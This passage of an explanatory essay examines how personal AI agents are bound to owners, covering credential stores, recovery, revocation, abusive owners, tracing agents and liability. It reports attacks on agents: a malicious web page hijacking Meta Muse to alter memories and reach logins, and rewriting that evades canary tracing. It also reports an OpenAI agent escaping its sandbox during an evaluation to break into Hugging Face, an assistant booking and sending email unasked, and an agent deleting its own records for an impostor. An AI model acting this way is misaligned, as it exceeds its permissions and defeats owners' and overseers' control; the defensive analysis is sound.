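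Meta had prepared for the theft of credentials for connected services. Muse keeps these credentials in a separate store, and a program outside the agent, called Sentinel, adds them to requests as they leave. The agent never holds Nora's email password, so nobody can trick it into revealing the password. Columbus notes that Wardle's flaw didn't defeat this arrangement. However, anyone who holds Nora's Muse token can still ask Muse to use her email.

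A second set of flaws did expose the store. On 20 November, the security firm NebuSec showed that a malicious web page could take over Muse's agent. KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the researchers read and altered the assistant's conversations and memories in a laboratory test without triggering a request for approval, and eventually reached the stored logins. An attacker with that access could plant false memories and steal credentials in one operation. NebuSec said that the attack hadn't affected real users and that the flaws had been fixed. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) also reports the fix, but Meta hadn't publicly confirmed it when KIberblick published its article on 22 November.

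A provider can also give an account away by mistake. In *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, Tangermann describes hackers who asked Meta's AI support assistant for access to other people's Instagram accounts and got it. If Nora's assistant relies on an account login, its binding is only as secure as the procedure for recovering that account.

### Protecting the record

The assistant shouldn't be able to write its own binding record. It can draft a change, such as adding Nora's sister to the allowlist, but Nora should confirm it in a separate program that the model doesn't control. This takes her a minute or two each time and makes the assistant feel less capable, because she can't make the change just by saying "let my sister message you."

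Blocking one tool isn't enough to stop an assistant from changing the binding or the tiers without the owner's consent. OpenClaw's gateway now refuses most configuration changes from the model, but by default a single trusted operator's agent can also run commands on the same machine. A misled agent might edit the configuration files directly unless the operating system prevents it. Keeping the record of the binding and tiers under a separate system account, or on another machine, prevents such edits but makes the assistant harder to install and maintain.

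A change to the record should also require fresh proof through a second channel, such as a passkey signature on a device that Nora registered earlier. If one impostor in a thousand can take over her Telegram account and one in a thousand can unlock her passkey device, only one in a million can do both, provided the two are independent. Often they are not, because if Telegram and the passkey are on the same phone, a thief who knows her PIN has both. Linked devices are also a risk. In his demonstration, Wardle controlled Muse on an iPhone with a token taken from a Mac, so a prompt inside the Muse app on Nora's phone would be poor protection against a stolen Muse token. Nora may also lose the passkey device and need another way to prove who she is.

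The gateway should notify the old owner at her old address before a change takes effect. Otherwise the notice goes to the new address, which may be Colin's. A delay, such as a day, would give Nora time to object, but it would also hold her up when a change is urgent. She could reasonably exempt changes that only reduce access, so that she can lower Imran's tier immediately. Removing an owner shouldn't count as a reduction, though, because an impostor might start by removing her.

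Finally, the gateway should log every change and keep the previous version, so Nora can see who changed what and undo it. The log must be out of the assistant's reach. In the impersonation case in *Agents of Chaos*, Ash deleted its own memory and records when a false owner asked, and a log in the same folder could have been deleted too. Restoring an allowlist is easy, but it doesn't recover money or unsend emails. False memories are harder to reverse because the assistant may have based other notes on them. SAFE-Mem records which input each claim came from, which would help Nora find those notes. A log of this kind also holds a detailed history of her contacts and decisions, which she has to protect too.

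These rules conflict with the idea of an assistant that updates itself. People choose OpenClaw partly because it remembers what they like and adds to its own abilities, and Nora would soon tire of an assistant that asked her to approve every new fact. A sensible compromise is to let it learn her tastes freely but require her approval for anything that affects whom it trusts. It could record without asking that she hates phone calls, but it would need her approval to record that Imran speaks for her.

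Some facts could fit either category. "My sister usually books the flights" might be a remark about family habits or a permission to spend Nora's money, and the backup address in Wang and colleagues' test looked like an ordinary preference. One workable check is whether the note names a person, address or account that the assistant might later act on. This would flag many harmless notes, including most of Nora's address book, so the assistant could store flagged notes as descriptions and ask her only when an action depends on one.

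## Transferring, recovering and revoking ownership

The record that binds an assistant to its owner has to be changeable, even though a permanent one would be the surest defence against Colin. Nora will replace her phone one day, and she may also sell the computer her assistant runs on, leave the job that pays for it, become too ill to give it instructions, or die. If the record were permanent, a lost passkey could leave the assistant acting on her old instructions with nobody able to correct it, and whoever bought her computer would have a machine that still took instructions from her.

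Recovery gives the same owner a new credential and should keep the assistant's memory. A transfer gives the assistant to a new owner, who usually shouldn't get that memory. Revocation takes back authority the owner has granted, without changing the owner.

### The resurrecting duckling

*The Resurrecting Duckling* (Stajano and Anderson, 1999) sets out the classic policy for changing a device's owner. The policy is designed for small wireless devices, such as hospital thermometers and household appliances, that can't look up their owner on a central server.

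The name comes from the work of the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, who described how a newly hatched duckling treats the first moving object that makes a sound as its mother. Under the policy, a new device treats whoever first sends it a secret key as its owner. Stajano and Anderson call this imprinting and recommend doing it by physical contact, which leaves no doubt about which two devices are involved. Afterwards the device may respond to other people, such as a nurse who wants a temperature reading, but only its owner controls it.

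Only "death" ends a device's tie to its owner. It erases the key and whatever else the device has stored for its owner, and lets someone else imprint the hardware. A stolen television is of little use to a thief who can't trigger its death, so Stajano and Anderson want it to be difficult and expensive to reset such a device without damaging it. They consider four triggers for death.

| What triggers death | Where it fits | Effect on Nora's assistant |
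|---|---|---|
| The end of a transaction | A thermometer that a doctor returns to its bowl of disinfectant | It would forget her after every task, which would suit an assistant in a hotel room better |
| A time limit | A device that can "die of old age" | A long stay in hospital could erase everything |
| The owner's order | Anything worth stealing | This works for a sale, but not if she has died or lost her key |
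| A master password that somebody else holds, such as the manufacturer | A device whose owner has lost the key | The machine becomes usable again, but anyone who fools the manufacturer can erase her assistant |

OpenClaw's pairing already resembles imprinting, since the first approval can determine who the owner is. The "death" that ends the relationship is less well protected, because anyone who controls the gateway machine can delete the ownership record.

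### An assistant with years of memory

Nora's assistant would lose years of notes if it died, whereas a thermometer would lose only a few readings. Death therefore suits a sale but is a poor remedy for a lost phone. Stajano's follow-up paper, *The Resurrecting Duckling – what next?*, recommends that owners leave backup copies of the key with trusted parties nearby. Without a backup, an owner whose dog chews the remote control may be left with appliances that accept no one's commands and can't be reset.

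He also separated the device that holds the key from the devices people use every day. An owner could keep the key device in a safe and take it out only to imprint new gadgets, which would then accept commands from her phone or watch. If Nora did this and then lost her phone, she would lose some permissions, which she could replace, but she would still be the owner.

Stajano also suggests a "godmother", someone the owner allows to change the device's rules and so take over if necessary. This would help if Nora were unconscious in hospital. But a godmother who can change every rule can also give herself the right to reset the device, imprint it again and shut Nora out. He tentatively suggests ranking the rules, so that a godmother could change minor ones but not the rule about who may reset the device. Nora's sister could then keep the bills paid without being able to remove Nora as owner.

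Sometimes a transfer should erase only part of the assistant's memory. A medical thermometer's patient data must be erased between uses but its calibration kept, so Stajano and Anderson give it two separate stores and don't let the patient's data influence the calibration. If Nora sells her flat with its smart heating, the buyer needs the boiler settings but not her diary. An assistant that writes ordinary notes will have mixed the two. "Heat the flat from three on Tuesdays, when Nora gets back from physiotherapy" is both a heating schedule and medical information. Starting the buyer with a blank memory and a short list of settings that Nora has checked would be safer than having a model pick out what is private.

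### What a wipe leaves behind

The duckling policy works because everything the owner gave the device is inside it, but an assistant's data and access can exist outside the owner's device. If Nora wipes her laptop, copies of the assistant's notes may survive in a backup, and the access tokens that her bank and mail provider issued will work until they expire or she cancels them. A dot runs on a computer in the cloud, so wiping her laptop wouldn't stop it.

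Even within one service, deleting one thing can leave others in place. ChatGPT's "Delete and turn off memory" command removes the remembered information in the user's memory summary but, according to OpenAI, doesn't delete past chats. Deleting the account goes much further, but OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account* warns that active advertising campaigns may keep running and accruing charges, and that a subscription bought through Apple continues until the customer cancels it.

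Zhou and Zhang point out that revocation can prevent less the further an action has progressed. Cancelling the assistant's access to Nora's mail stops it from reading more, but doesn't affect what it has already copied. Once it has sent an order to a shop, stopping the order requires the shop's cooperation, and nobody can recall information that has reached another person. If the shop's reply never arrives, revocation blocks a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. The assistant should therefore keep a record of the order until the shop confirms what happened, and a wipe would destroy that record.

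Before a transfer, Nora should stop the running tasks and settle any that are uncertain. She should then cancel the assistant's access at each connected service, and finally erase its memory.

### When a delegation stops counting

Cancelling access requires an exact test of whether a delegation still counts. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, give one for a system that records agents' identities and permissions on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. For a person u, an agent A, an action p and a time t:

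Authorised(u, A, p, t) ⇔ (u, A) ∈ Own, and (u, A, p, t₁, t₂) ∈ Del for some t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂, and not Revoked(u, A, p, t)

In words, the person owns the agent, has delegated this action to it for a period that includes now, and hasn't revoked the delegation. Suppose Nora lets her assistant pay household bills of up to £1,000 from 1 to 30 November, then revokes that permission on 16 November.

| Date of payment | Nora owns the agent | Delegation in force | Not revoked | Result |
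|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| 10 November | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| 20 November | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| 2 December | Yes | No | No | Refused |

If she had given the assistant to Sam on 12 November, her delegation would have failed the ownership test from then on, and Sam would have had to grant a new one. Ramil and colleagues have no rule for changing an agent's owner, so a system would also need something like the duckling policy.

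Their condition also doesn't account for whether the owner is alive or able to decide. If Nora died on 12 November and nobody revoked the delegation, the assistant could keep paying bills until the end of the month. The expiry date is the only part of the test that stops an agent without anyone having to act, which is a good reason to keep delegations short.

A payment already on its way can also become final before a revocation does, because the t in the condition is the moment when the ledger makes an entry final, which comes some time after somebody submits it. Ramil and colleagues recommend a compulsory delay for large transactions. In their example, a trade must wait 64 ledger blocks (about 13 minutes), while a revocation becomes final after about 20 blocks (four minutes).

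Suppose Nora's bank used the same delays. At 10:00 on 16 November, her assistant submits a £900 payment for a boiler repair, which can go out at about 10:13. If she revokes the delegation at 10:01, the revocation is final at 10:05 and the bank refuses the payment. If she revokes it at 10:10, the revocation is final at 10:14, when the money has probably gone. She has until just before 10:09 to stop the payment. One step in the researchers' proof assumes that any revocation submitted during the wait is early enough, but their own example of a late revocation contradicts this.

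### Withdrawing one of several permissions

An agent can get its authority from more than one person. Suppose Nora and Sam have each authorised a shopping agent to order groceries, and it hands deliveries to a courier company's agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for what happens when Nora withdraws her permission. They draw the delegations as a graph G, with links from people to agents and from agents to other agents. When somebody withdraws a link e, the agents that lose their authority are

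reach(G) − reach(G without e)

where reach(G) is the set of agents that a chain of valid links connects to someone entitled to grant authority. An agent therefore loses its authority only if every such chain used the withdrawn link. Sam's link remains, so both the shopping agent and the courier's agent keep working.

Simpler methods revoke too much or too little. Cutting off everything downstream of Nora's link would leave Sam without groceries. If the method cut off only the agents that one organisation runs, the courier's agent could keep its authority even if that authority had come only from Nora.

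When two people withdraw permission at the same time, the program must calculate the effect of both withdrawals together. Suppose Nora and Sam both withdraw. If the program checked each withdrawal separately, each check would show that the other person's link still authorized the shopping agent. The program would then leave the agent running with nobody's permission.

Liu and colleagues tested 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and ran each 20 times. Agents with several sources of authority appeared in 13 of the 25. VERA kept a shared agent running in all 320 cases where cutting off everything downstream would have wrongly stopped it. The tests show that the problem occurs in real agent software, but not how common it is in households. VERA doesn't ensure that agents learn of a withdrawal promptly, so an agent may keep acting on authority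 that has been withdrawn.

The rule assumes that one person's permission is enough. If Nora and Sam had agreed that payments from their joint account need permission from both of them, the system would need a different rule that stops the payments when either person withdraws permission. The system should also apply the rule to each permission separately. Otherwise, it could keep charging Nora's card after she withdraws permission, because Sam still wants groceries.

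### Account recovery as a second way in

When Nora loses her passkey, somebody has to decide whether the person asking for a new one is Nora. Anyone who passes that check controls the assistant, so its security depends most on the weakest way to gain ownership.

Suppose that Colin has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of getting past her passkey and a 1 in 100 chance of getting past recovery by email. If the two are independent, his overall chance is

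1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.0101

Nearly all of the takeover risk comes from email, and a better passkey would hardly change it. But if Nora has a 1 in 50 chance of losing her passkey and a 1 in 100 chance of losing her email, adding email recovery cuts her risk of permanent lockout from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000. These figures are invented, but any extra recovery route makes lockout less likely and takeover more likely.

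Email is a particularly poor recovery route for a personal assistant that reads its owner's inbox, because someone who misleads the assistant might get it to reveal a recovery message. The assistant account may also give access to other services. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that since September people have been able to sign in to participating products from other companies with a ChatGPT account.

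OpenAI has two account recovery arrangements. Ordinarily, a customer who can't use any of their extra sign-in factors contacts support and completes a verification process that can take a few days. OpenAI then provides a one-time login by email. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes a stricter arrangement, which turns off password sign-in and recovery by email or text message. OpenAI explains that an attacker who has taken over someone's inbox or phone number might otherwise use it to get into the account.

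Customers who choose the strict option must register at least two passkeys or security keys, including one that works across devices, and save a set of recovery keys. Each recovery key works once, and the account unlocks 48 hours after somebody enters one. Support staff can't restore access, so nobody can trick them into giving the account away, as hackers did with Meta's support assistant. However, a customer who loses every sign-in method and all the recovery keys may lose the account permanently. Switching the option off restores email recovery, so the option's protection also depends on the check OpenAI makes before allowing the change.

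Other services could combine the common methods differently.

| Method | Risk of lockout | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery codes | High if the only copy is in a house that burns down | Anyone who finds a copy can use it, including people at home |
| Trusted contacts | Contacts move away, fall out with the owner or die | A contact may be dishonest, or believe an impostor |
| Identity documents | Low for most people, but high for those without current papers or with a changed name | Relatives may have the documents, and forgers can copy them |
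| Waiting period | Only delays recovery | Lower, if the owner hears of the attempt and can stop it |

Requiring several contacts to agree makes fraudulent recovery much less likely. Suppose Nora names three people, Colin has a 5% chance of fooling each one, and each has a 10% chance of being unreachable when she needs them. If any one of them can restore her access, Colin succeeds 14% of the time and she is locked out 0.1% of the time. If two must agree, Colin succeeds only 0.7% of the time, but Nora's risk of being locked out rises to 2.8%. This assumes that the contacts act independently, which three members of the same family probably don't.

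A waiting period proves nothing by itself, so it has to be combined with another method. Two days is a long time if the assistant is making bad payments, but too short for Nora to respond if she is trekking without a signal. She would probably do best with security keys in two buildings, recovery codes in a third place, and a wait during which she can cancel the recovery attempt from any of her devices.

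### When the owner is the danger

Sometimes other people need protection from the owner. In another household, Dan set up the assistant, the speaker and the front-door lock on his own account. His wife, Priya, uses them every day. Dan knows the passcode to her phone, can read what she asks the assistant and can see when she opens the door. If he is abusive, the checks work in his favour, because he is the owner and she has only the tier he chose for her.

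*A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018), a qualitative study with 89 participants, found that many attacks by abusive partners needed little technical skill. An abuser who owned the victim's device or account, or knew the password, could use the same menus as anybody else. The study predates today's assistants, which make this kind of abuse easier because Dan could ask for a summary of Priya's week.

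*Stories from Survivors* (Matthews, O'Leary et al., 2017) divides survivors' use of technology into phases of physical control, escape and life apart. A protection that helps in one phase can do harm in another.

While Priya lives with Dan, she might use ChatGPT's locked chats, which OpenAI introduced in October 2026. These chats are hidden from the main history and search, and open with a four-digit PIN or the device's authentication. The lock would stop a casual reader, but Dan could watch her enter the PIN or press her finger to the sensor while she sleeps. He might also demand to see any locked chat he found. Passkeys and face checks can't show whether she was willing either. A separate account is safer if she uses it only on a device he can't reach, because the ChatGPT app can keep two accounts signed in on one phone, and whoever holds the phone can switch between them.

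When she leaves, some of the safeguards against Colin work against her. Notifying the existing owner before a change would warn Dan, and a delay would give him time to react. Strict recovery could help or hurt her. Turning off email recovery shuts Dan out if he can read the inbox that recovers her account. But if he set up the account and kept the keys, it locks her out, and support can't let her back in.

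Monitoring tools can help an abuser as well as the account's owner. ChatGPT's security history lists the time, location and device of each sign-in, so it can show Priya that Dan has been using her account. If he still has access after she leaves, it may also show him roughly where she is. Signing out every device would stop him, but he would notice. The order and timing of these steps matter a great deal, so she would do well to plan them with a domestic-abuse adviser and save any evidence first.

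It would be better for a provider to let Priya leave without anyone's permission than to transfer the assistant to anyone who reports abuse. Dan could make the same report about her, and whoever received the assistant would also get the other person's mail. Priya should be able to copy her own messages and disconnect her calendar and voice profile without the assistant alerting Dan.

Control of the front door is harder to settle if Dan has to move out and Priya stays. With a court order, the lock's maker could reset the lock, the equivalent of the duckling's death, and let Priya imprint it again. She would then control the door without getting any of Dan's data. Couples could avoid part of the problem by keeping separate accounts from the start, though an abuser who insists on setting everything up is unlikely to agree to that.

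### Deletion, death and leaving a job

OpenAI can't reactivate a deleted account. It deletes the data within 30 days, apart from a limited set that it may keep for longer where the law requires or permits. Someone who can't sign in can request deletion by verifying the account's email address or phone number, or by going through an ownership review if they can't access either. These checks need to be as strong as those for recovery, because an impostor who couldn't use Nora's assistant might still be able to destroy it.

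After a customer dies, relatives can stop future renewals through an Apple or Google account they are already authorised to manage. They can also ask OpenAI to delete the customer's account, even without access to the customer's email, and OpenAI reviews that request separately from any dispute about charges. Neither step gives them the chats or control of a dot. This is a sensible default, since Nora's chats contain other people's confidences and she may not have wanted her family to read them. But her executor may need to know which bills the assistant was paying, so Nora could leave a list of its regular payments and connected accounts. She could also name somebody to stop the assistant. Her sister's authority as godmother should end when Nora dies, as a lasting power of attorney would in England.

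Employers have much of the control over accounts used at work. Members of ChatGPT's Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces can't delete their own accounts and have to ask their organisation. An Enterprise employer can still access locked chats, because they stay in the logs available through OpenAI's compliance platform (OpenAI, 2026).

The most consequential choice may be whether to merge a personal account into an employer's workspace, which can come up on the first day of a job. According to OpenAI, if someone merges their account when joining a Business workspace, all their conversations and memories move there, their personal workspace is permanently deleted, and they can't undo the merge. If Nora merged her account in her first week, years of private notes would be in her employer's workspace when she resigned. If she declined, her personal workspace would stay separate.

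Nora's employer needs to cut off her assistant's access to company mail on her last day without stopping work that others rely on. If a colleague has also authorised the agent that compiles the weekly sales report, VERA's rule would keep it running. If only Nora authorised it, a colleague has to take it over before she leaves.

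## Effects on other people and responsibility for the agent's actions

A perfect binding would make Nora's assistant act only for her. That would protect her from Colin, but she could still use the assistant against him, and Imran could still be harmed by what it writes down about him.

Nora's interest in controlling her assistant is one of three at stake. The people it contacts or keeps notes on have an interest in being treated decently, although they have no say in its settings. The public has an interest in knowing who is responsible when an agent does harm. These interests can conflict. For example, encrypting the assistant's memory so that only Nora can read it protects it from thieves, but also keeps out an investigator who suspects her of fraud.

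### Bystanders in the assistant's memory

Meta's Muse keeps pages about its owner's contacts, which can include people who have never used Muse. According to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), which examined Muse's internal instructions, the agent updates these pages every hour from the chats, messages and emails it has read. The pages record how the owner and a contact met, what interests they share, what they have argued about, and "tensions and alliances" in their social group.

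If Nora used Muse and complained to it about Imran, it might record that he is touchy about deadlines and has fallen out with a colleague. He couldn't read or correct the note, and he might never learn that it existed. TIME reported 4 million Muse users in early October. If each user's agent kept one page on each of 50 people, there would be 200 million pages, though many would describe the same people.

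Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. A spokesperson replied that Muse remembers what matters to its owner, including information the owner chooses to share about others, to be helpful. Meta (2026) gives the example of Muse remembering friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. The company also says that other people's agents can't reach an owner's Muse, that Muse doesn't share conversations or stored data with Meta's advertising systems, and that owners can tell it to forget specific things.

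These protections are useful, but the owner holds all the controls. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that people who don't use Muse have no way to opt out. "Chooses to share" also overstates how much Nora decides when she connects her inbox once and the agent reads years of other people's letters. Even if she asks Muse to forget something, TIME found that the message it came from isn't necessarily erased, and that the agent is instructed not to point this out.

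It is harder to establish how much of this reaches Meta. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes the owner's cloud computer as the main store, with limited data leaving it to run the model and monitor the system. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that, by default, Meta can use the queries people send to its models, but they can turn this off. Meta told TIME that it uses lessons from people's agents to improve the product, after removing identifying details.

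Naidu (2025) reported in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers information that other people give Meta's AI about a user. The policy predates Muse, so it doesn't show how Meta handles Muse's pages.

The best defence of such pages is that people have always kept notes on each other. Nora could write the same things in a diary, and few people would give Imran a veto over it. It would also be dangerous to plan dinner with an assistant that couldn't remember Sam's nut allergy. But unlike a diary, the assistant draws its own conclusions from its notes every hour, keeps them on a company's computer and sends emails based on them. The comparison therefore justifies remembering the allergy much better than keeping a running assessment of who has quarrelled with whom. A sensible default would be to store only what a task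 needs about other people, and to let it expire.

Meta plans to release a version of Muse later this year that encrypts everything with a key only the owner holds. This would stop Meta from reading Imran's page, but presumably also from deleting it if he asked, so only Nora could delete it.

### When the owner is the wrongdoer

Suppose Nora finds Imran's email password on a sticky note and tells her assistant to sign in and read what he has been saying about her. She confirms the request with her passkey. Her effective tier is 3, so the illustrative rule allows the request. The provider's fixed limits might still block it, but someone has to decide what those limits should be.

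One view is that an assistant should be loyal in the way a fiduciary is, meaning someone, such as a lawyer or trustee, who must by law put the client's interests ahead of their own. EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, an analysis from a US privacy group, warns that the word "agent" may suggest a duty to work in the user's best interest, which today's agents do not have.

The case for making the assistant a fiduciary starts with how much it knows about its owner. TIME found that Muse's instructions tell it to learn which kinds of prompts work best on its owner. A fiduciary would be allowed to use that knowledge to help Nora get to bed earlier, but not to keep her using the product. Loyalty also lets Nora be candid. If she thought her assistant might report her, she would stop asking it about a mistake on her tax return when she most needed advice. And the assistant often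 knows too little to judge her. If she checks Imran's mail, for example, he may be in hospital and have asked her to.

However, human fiduciaries have never owed unlimited loyalty. A lawyer must keep a client's secrets but may not help the client commit fraud. The argument for loyalty is therefore a strong reason for the assistant to favor Nora over a provider with interests of its own, but a much weaker reason to obey her when she wants to harm somebody.

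The rival view is that an assistant should obey the law as well as its owner. Until recently, harassing two hundred people took either a great deal of time or accomplices, who could refuse, talk to the police or worry about prison. An obedient agent removes the need for either, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter software as it deters people. The law also has an advantage over a company's own moral code, at least in a democracy, because elected representatives made it in public and it applies to every provider.

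| What the owner asks for | Agent that is only loyal | Agent that also obeys the law |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate a bill without revealing the most she would pay | Does it | Does it |
| Read Imran's mail with a password she found | Does it | Refuses |
| Write a cruel but lawful post about Sam | Does it | Does it |
| Help organise a peaceful protest that the government has banned | Does it | Refuses |

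An assistant that obeys the law protects Imran but not Sam, and in the last case it becomes a tool of a repressive government. Laws also differ between countries and leave room for interpretation, and most people break minor ones without much guilt. Owners would soon stop using an assistant that refused to give them directions when they were driving slightly over the speed limit.

The assistant's response to a suspected crime also matters. Suppose one request in 10,000 asks for help with a serious crime, and the assistant recognises 95% of these but wrongly suspects 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 requests, it will suspect about one guilty person and 100 innocent ones. If it only refuses, the innocent people are annoyed and do the task themselves. If it reports everyone it suspects, about 100 innocent people come under investigation for each guilty one. These figures are invented, but routine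 reporting would make sense only if serious crimes were far more common among requests or the assistant's judgment were far better.

The most defensible rule is that an assistant should refuse requests that would clearly and seriously harm others, say openly that it is refusing, and otherwise keep its owner's confidences. A threat to somebody's life might justify breaking a confidence. Under this rule, the assistant would still help with a lot of less serious wrongdoing, so the people affected need a way to find the owner afterwards.

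### Tracing an agent to its owner

People who receive an agent's messages often can't tell whose agent it is. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), this is because the victim sees what the agent does and the company that hosts the model sees which account is using it, but neither can connect the two.

In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in its evaluation. The source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

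Chocron and colleagues propose planting a "canary", a distinctive signal, in something the agent will read. Suppose someone's assistant sends a small hotel fifty emails a day demanding a refund. The hotel complains to an authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team, which replies to the agent with an invented reference number and notes the time. The body then asks model companies to search their logs for that number within a narrow window around that time. The company that finds it can identify the account and warn the owner or stop the agent. Owners don't have to register their agents in advance, and the agent doesn't have to cooperate.

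If the owner isn't trying to hide, an exact search is enough. In the tests, it recovered every reference code placed in a conversation. Codes on web pages are less reliable because an agent's software may strip them out before the model sees the text.

A scammer can go further and have software rewrite every incoming message, which destroys the code. For hostile owners, the researchers therefore use features of meaning and style, such as a caller's mood or conversational habits. The authorised body secretly picks a set K of k features from a longer list and works them into its messages. The model company uses a classifier to find the set P of listed features in each session, and reports a match if enough of them belong to K:

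|P ∩ K| ≥ m

In the conversation tests, the list had 30 features. With k = 5, there are 142,506 possible secret sets. If m = 3 and detection is perfect, a scammer who erases 15 of the 30 features would escape half the time, and one who wants to be certain of escaping would have to erase at least 28. The researchers choose features that the agent needs for its task, so erasing them should make the scam less effective.

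The table shows how often the method found the marked sessions with five planted features. The targeted rewriter knew the full list but not the secret set.

| Setting | Features needed | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
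| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting nearly defeated the method in conversations, where many scams take place. Planting nine features instead of five helped a lot. With nine, the method still found 84.7% of the conversations after targeted rewriting in a separate test. The rewriting more than doubled the messages' length and lost over a quarter of the names and numbers in them, which would hamper most scams.

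Wrong matches are the bigger problem for innocent owners. If 10,000 conversations are active during the search window, a false-match rate of 1.5% produces 150 wrong matches and one correct one. Planting nine features and requiring six for a match lowers the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 wrong matches, but the search then finds only 79% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues intend the result as a ranked list for people to review, which is the right way to use it. Suspending every account on the list would be indefensible. The rates may differ in real use because a small language model wrote the test conversations.

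The method reduces privacy even when it works. Model companies must keep a record of what each agent read, linked to an account, and must scan the sessions of everyone active at the time. The requesting body doesn't see unrelated sessions, and the researchers want requests restricted to authorised parties and open to audit. But the model company keeps each request secret from the agent's owner, so a corrupt official could use the same procedure to identify a journalist through their research agent.

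Log searches also conflict with strong encryption. If Meta can't read a confidential Muse's conversations, it can't search them for a canary, so a provider may have to choose between encryption and log searches. Log searches also can't reach an owner who runs a model entirely on her own machine, because there is no model company to ask.

### China's divided register

A government could instead register agents before anything goes wrong. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese system that divides the link between an agent and its owner among state bodies. They include the system's architect and staff of institutions that run it, so they are well informed but not independent. They wrote before the public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, so they report no results from real use.

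| Party | What it holds or sees | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | A reference number and the identity of the person it stands for | Which agents the person has |
| State Information Center | The same reference number and the agents linked to it | Who the person is |
| China Internet Network Information Center | The agent's public address and key | Any link to a person |
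| Online service | The agent's address and proof that a verified person or organisation stands behind it | Who that is |

If Nora lived in China, she would prove her identity once, with a face check by the ministry's service. The ministry would send the State Information Center a reference number and confirmation that she is a real person, but not her name. She would then register her assistant's public key with the center, which would issue a credential. Whenever a service required it, her assistant would use the credential to produce fresh proof that it is bound to a verified person. The service would keep that proof as a record of the call.

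If the assistant cheated a shop, the shop couldn't find out who owned it. Only a legal authority can rejoin the two halves:

agent → reference number (State Information Center)

reference number → person (Ministry of Public Security)

The authority first compels the center to disclose the reference number for the agent, then compels the ministry to name the person. A thief or corrupt insider at one office gets only half of the information linking an agent to its owner, which is a clear improvement on a single database of agents and owners.

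But the two halves are separate only because two institutions keep them apart. He and colleagues say that no technical barrier would stop a state from joining them by ordering both offices to cooperate. The system doesn't tell the owner about a trace, and no single body can combine the two offices' logs to check whether traces were proper. The center can also see which agents share an owner and could technically cut them all off, although the rules require a formal request from an authorised agency first.

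He and colleagues concede that abuse would be harder under a cryptographic design in which several parties must each contribute before anyone can identify the owner. They add that the state would probably appoint those parties too.

Binding an agent in this way is voluntary under current law, and the system doesn't prohibit unbound agents, but services may require the credential. If Nora's bank, the railway and most online shops did so, she could still decline, but her assistant could do little for her. He et al. acknowledge that the pressure to bind grows as more services require proof, and say that the whole system would need to be reassessed if binding became a legal duty.

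The register can also identify the wrong person. Since the face check happens only once, a fraudster could pay a stranger to pass it and then link any number of agents in the stranger's name.

### Traceable or anonymous

He and colleagues argue for traceability by comparing four ways to hold agents to account. Observers can watch what agents do, agents can build up reputations, and technical limits can block some harm in advance. Only the fourth, a reliable way to trace an action to a legal person, gives a victim somebody to sue. The argument is convincing for large frauds, but it somewhat overstates the need to identify the owner when losses are small, because a provider or an insurer could compensate the victim without anyone naming the owner.

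Owners can have good reasons to stay anonymous to the people their agents deal with. A shop that knew an agent was acting for Nora could set its prices by what it knows about her. Priya, who is planning to leave Dan, might want an agent to enquire about flats without giving her name. The design proposed by He and colleagues withholds the owner's identity from every business, and they warn that businesses tend to exploit an identity once they have it.

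An owner can therefore be anonymous to shops and still be traceable by a court. The harder disagreement is about the court. He and colleagues propose asking whether an owner has more to fear from companies or from the state. If the state is the greater danger, they favour letting people hold their own credentials. If judges can't credibly restrain the authorities, they say that nobody should deploy a system like theirs. They decline to judge whether China meets that condition, so the most important question about their system, whether it should be deployed there, remains open.

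Even a well-run register can't guarantee anonymity, because an agent that makes appointments with one household's dentist, school and plumber reveals whose it is. It would make sense to require traceability only for actions with legal consequences, such as payments or contracts, since nobody needs to know who is behind an agent that reads a train timetable. The Chinese system allows this distinction, because services that don't need proof may accept calls without it.

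### Who answers for an unauthorised act

Identifying the owner doesn't settle who should pay. *EqualAI CEO* (Vogel, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of an organisation that promotes AI governance, collects several cases involving an assistant called Instinct. One investor said it had sent an email for her without asking. Another asked it to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table, which cost him a $200 cancellation fee.

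The restaurant held a table in good faith, and the customer had asked only for a search. The fairest result would be for the provider to pay the fee if the log shows that he asked only for a search, and for the customer to pay if he had told the assistant to make bookings without asking. The log is therefore important evidence, so the provider shouldn't hold the only copy.

Vogel reports that California now prevents companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but this doesn't determine how an owner and a provider should share a loss. Vogel also mentions a proposal by two US senators, Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, to extend the federal law against hacking to anyone who builds or runs an agent that does damage through recklessness. Much would depend on how courts read "recklessness". An owner who kept the normal safeguards on would have a better defence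 than one who gave an agent every password and switched off its approval prompts.

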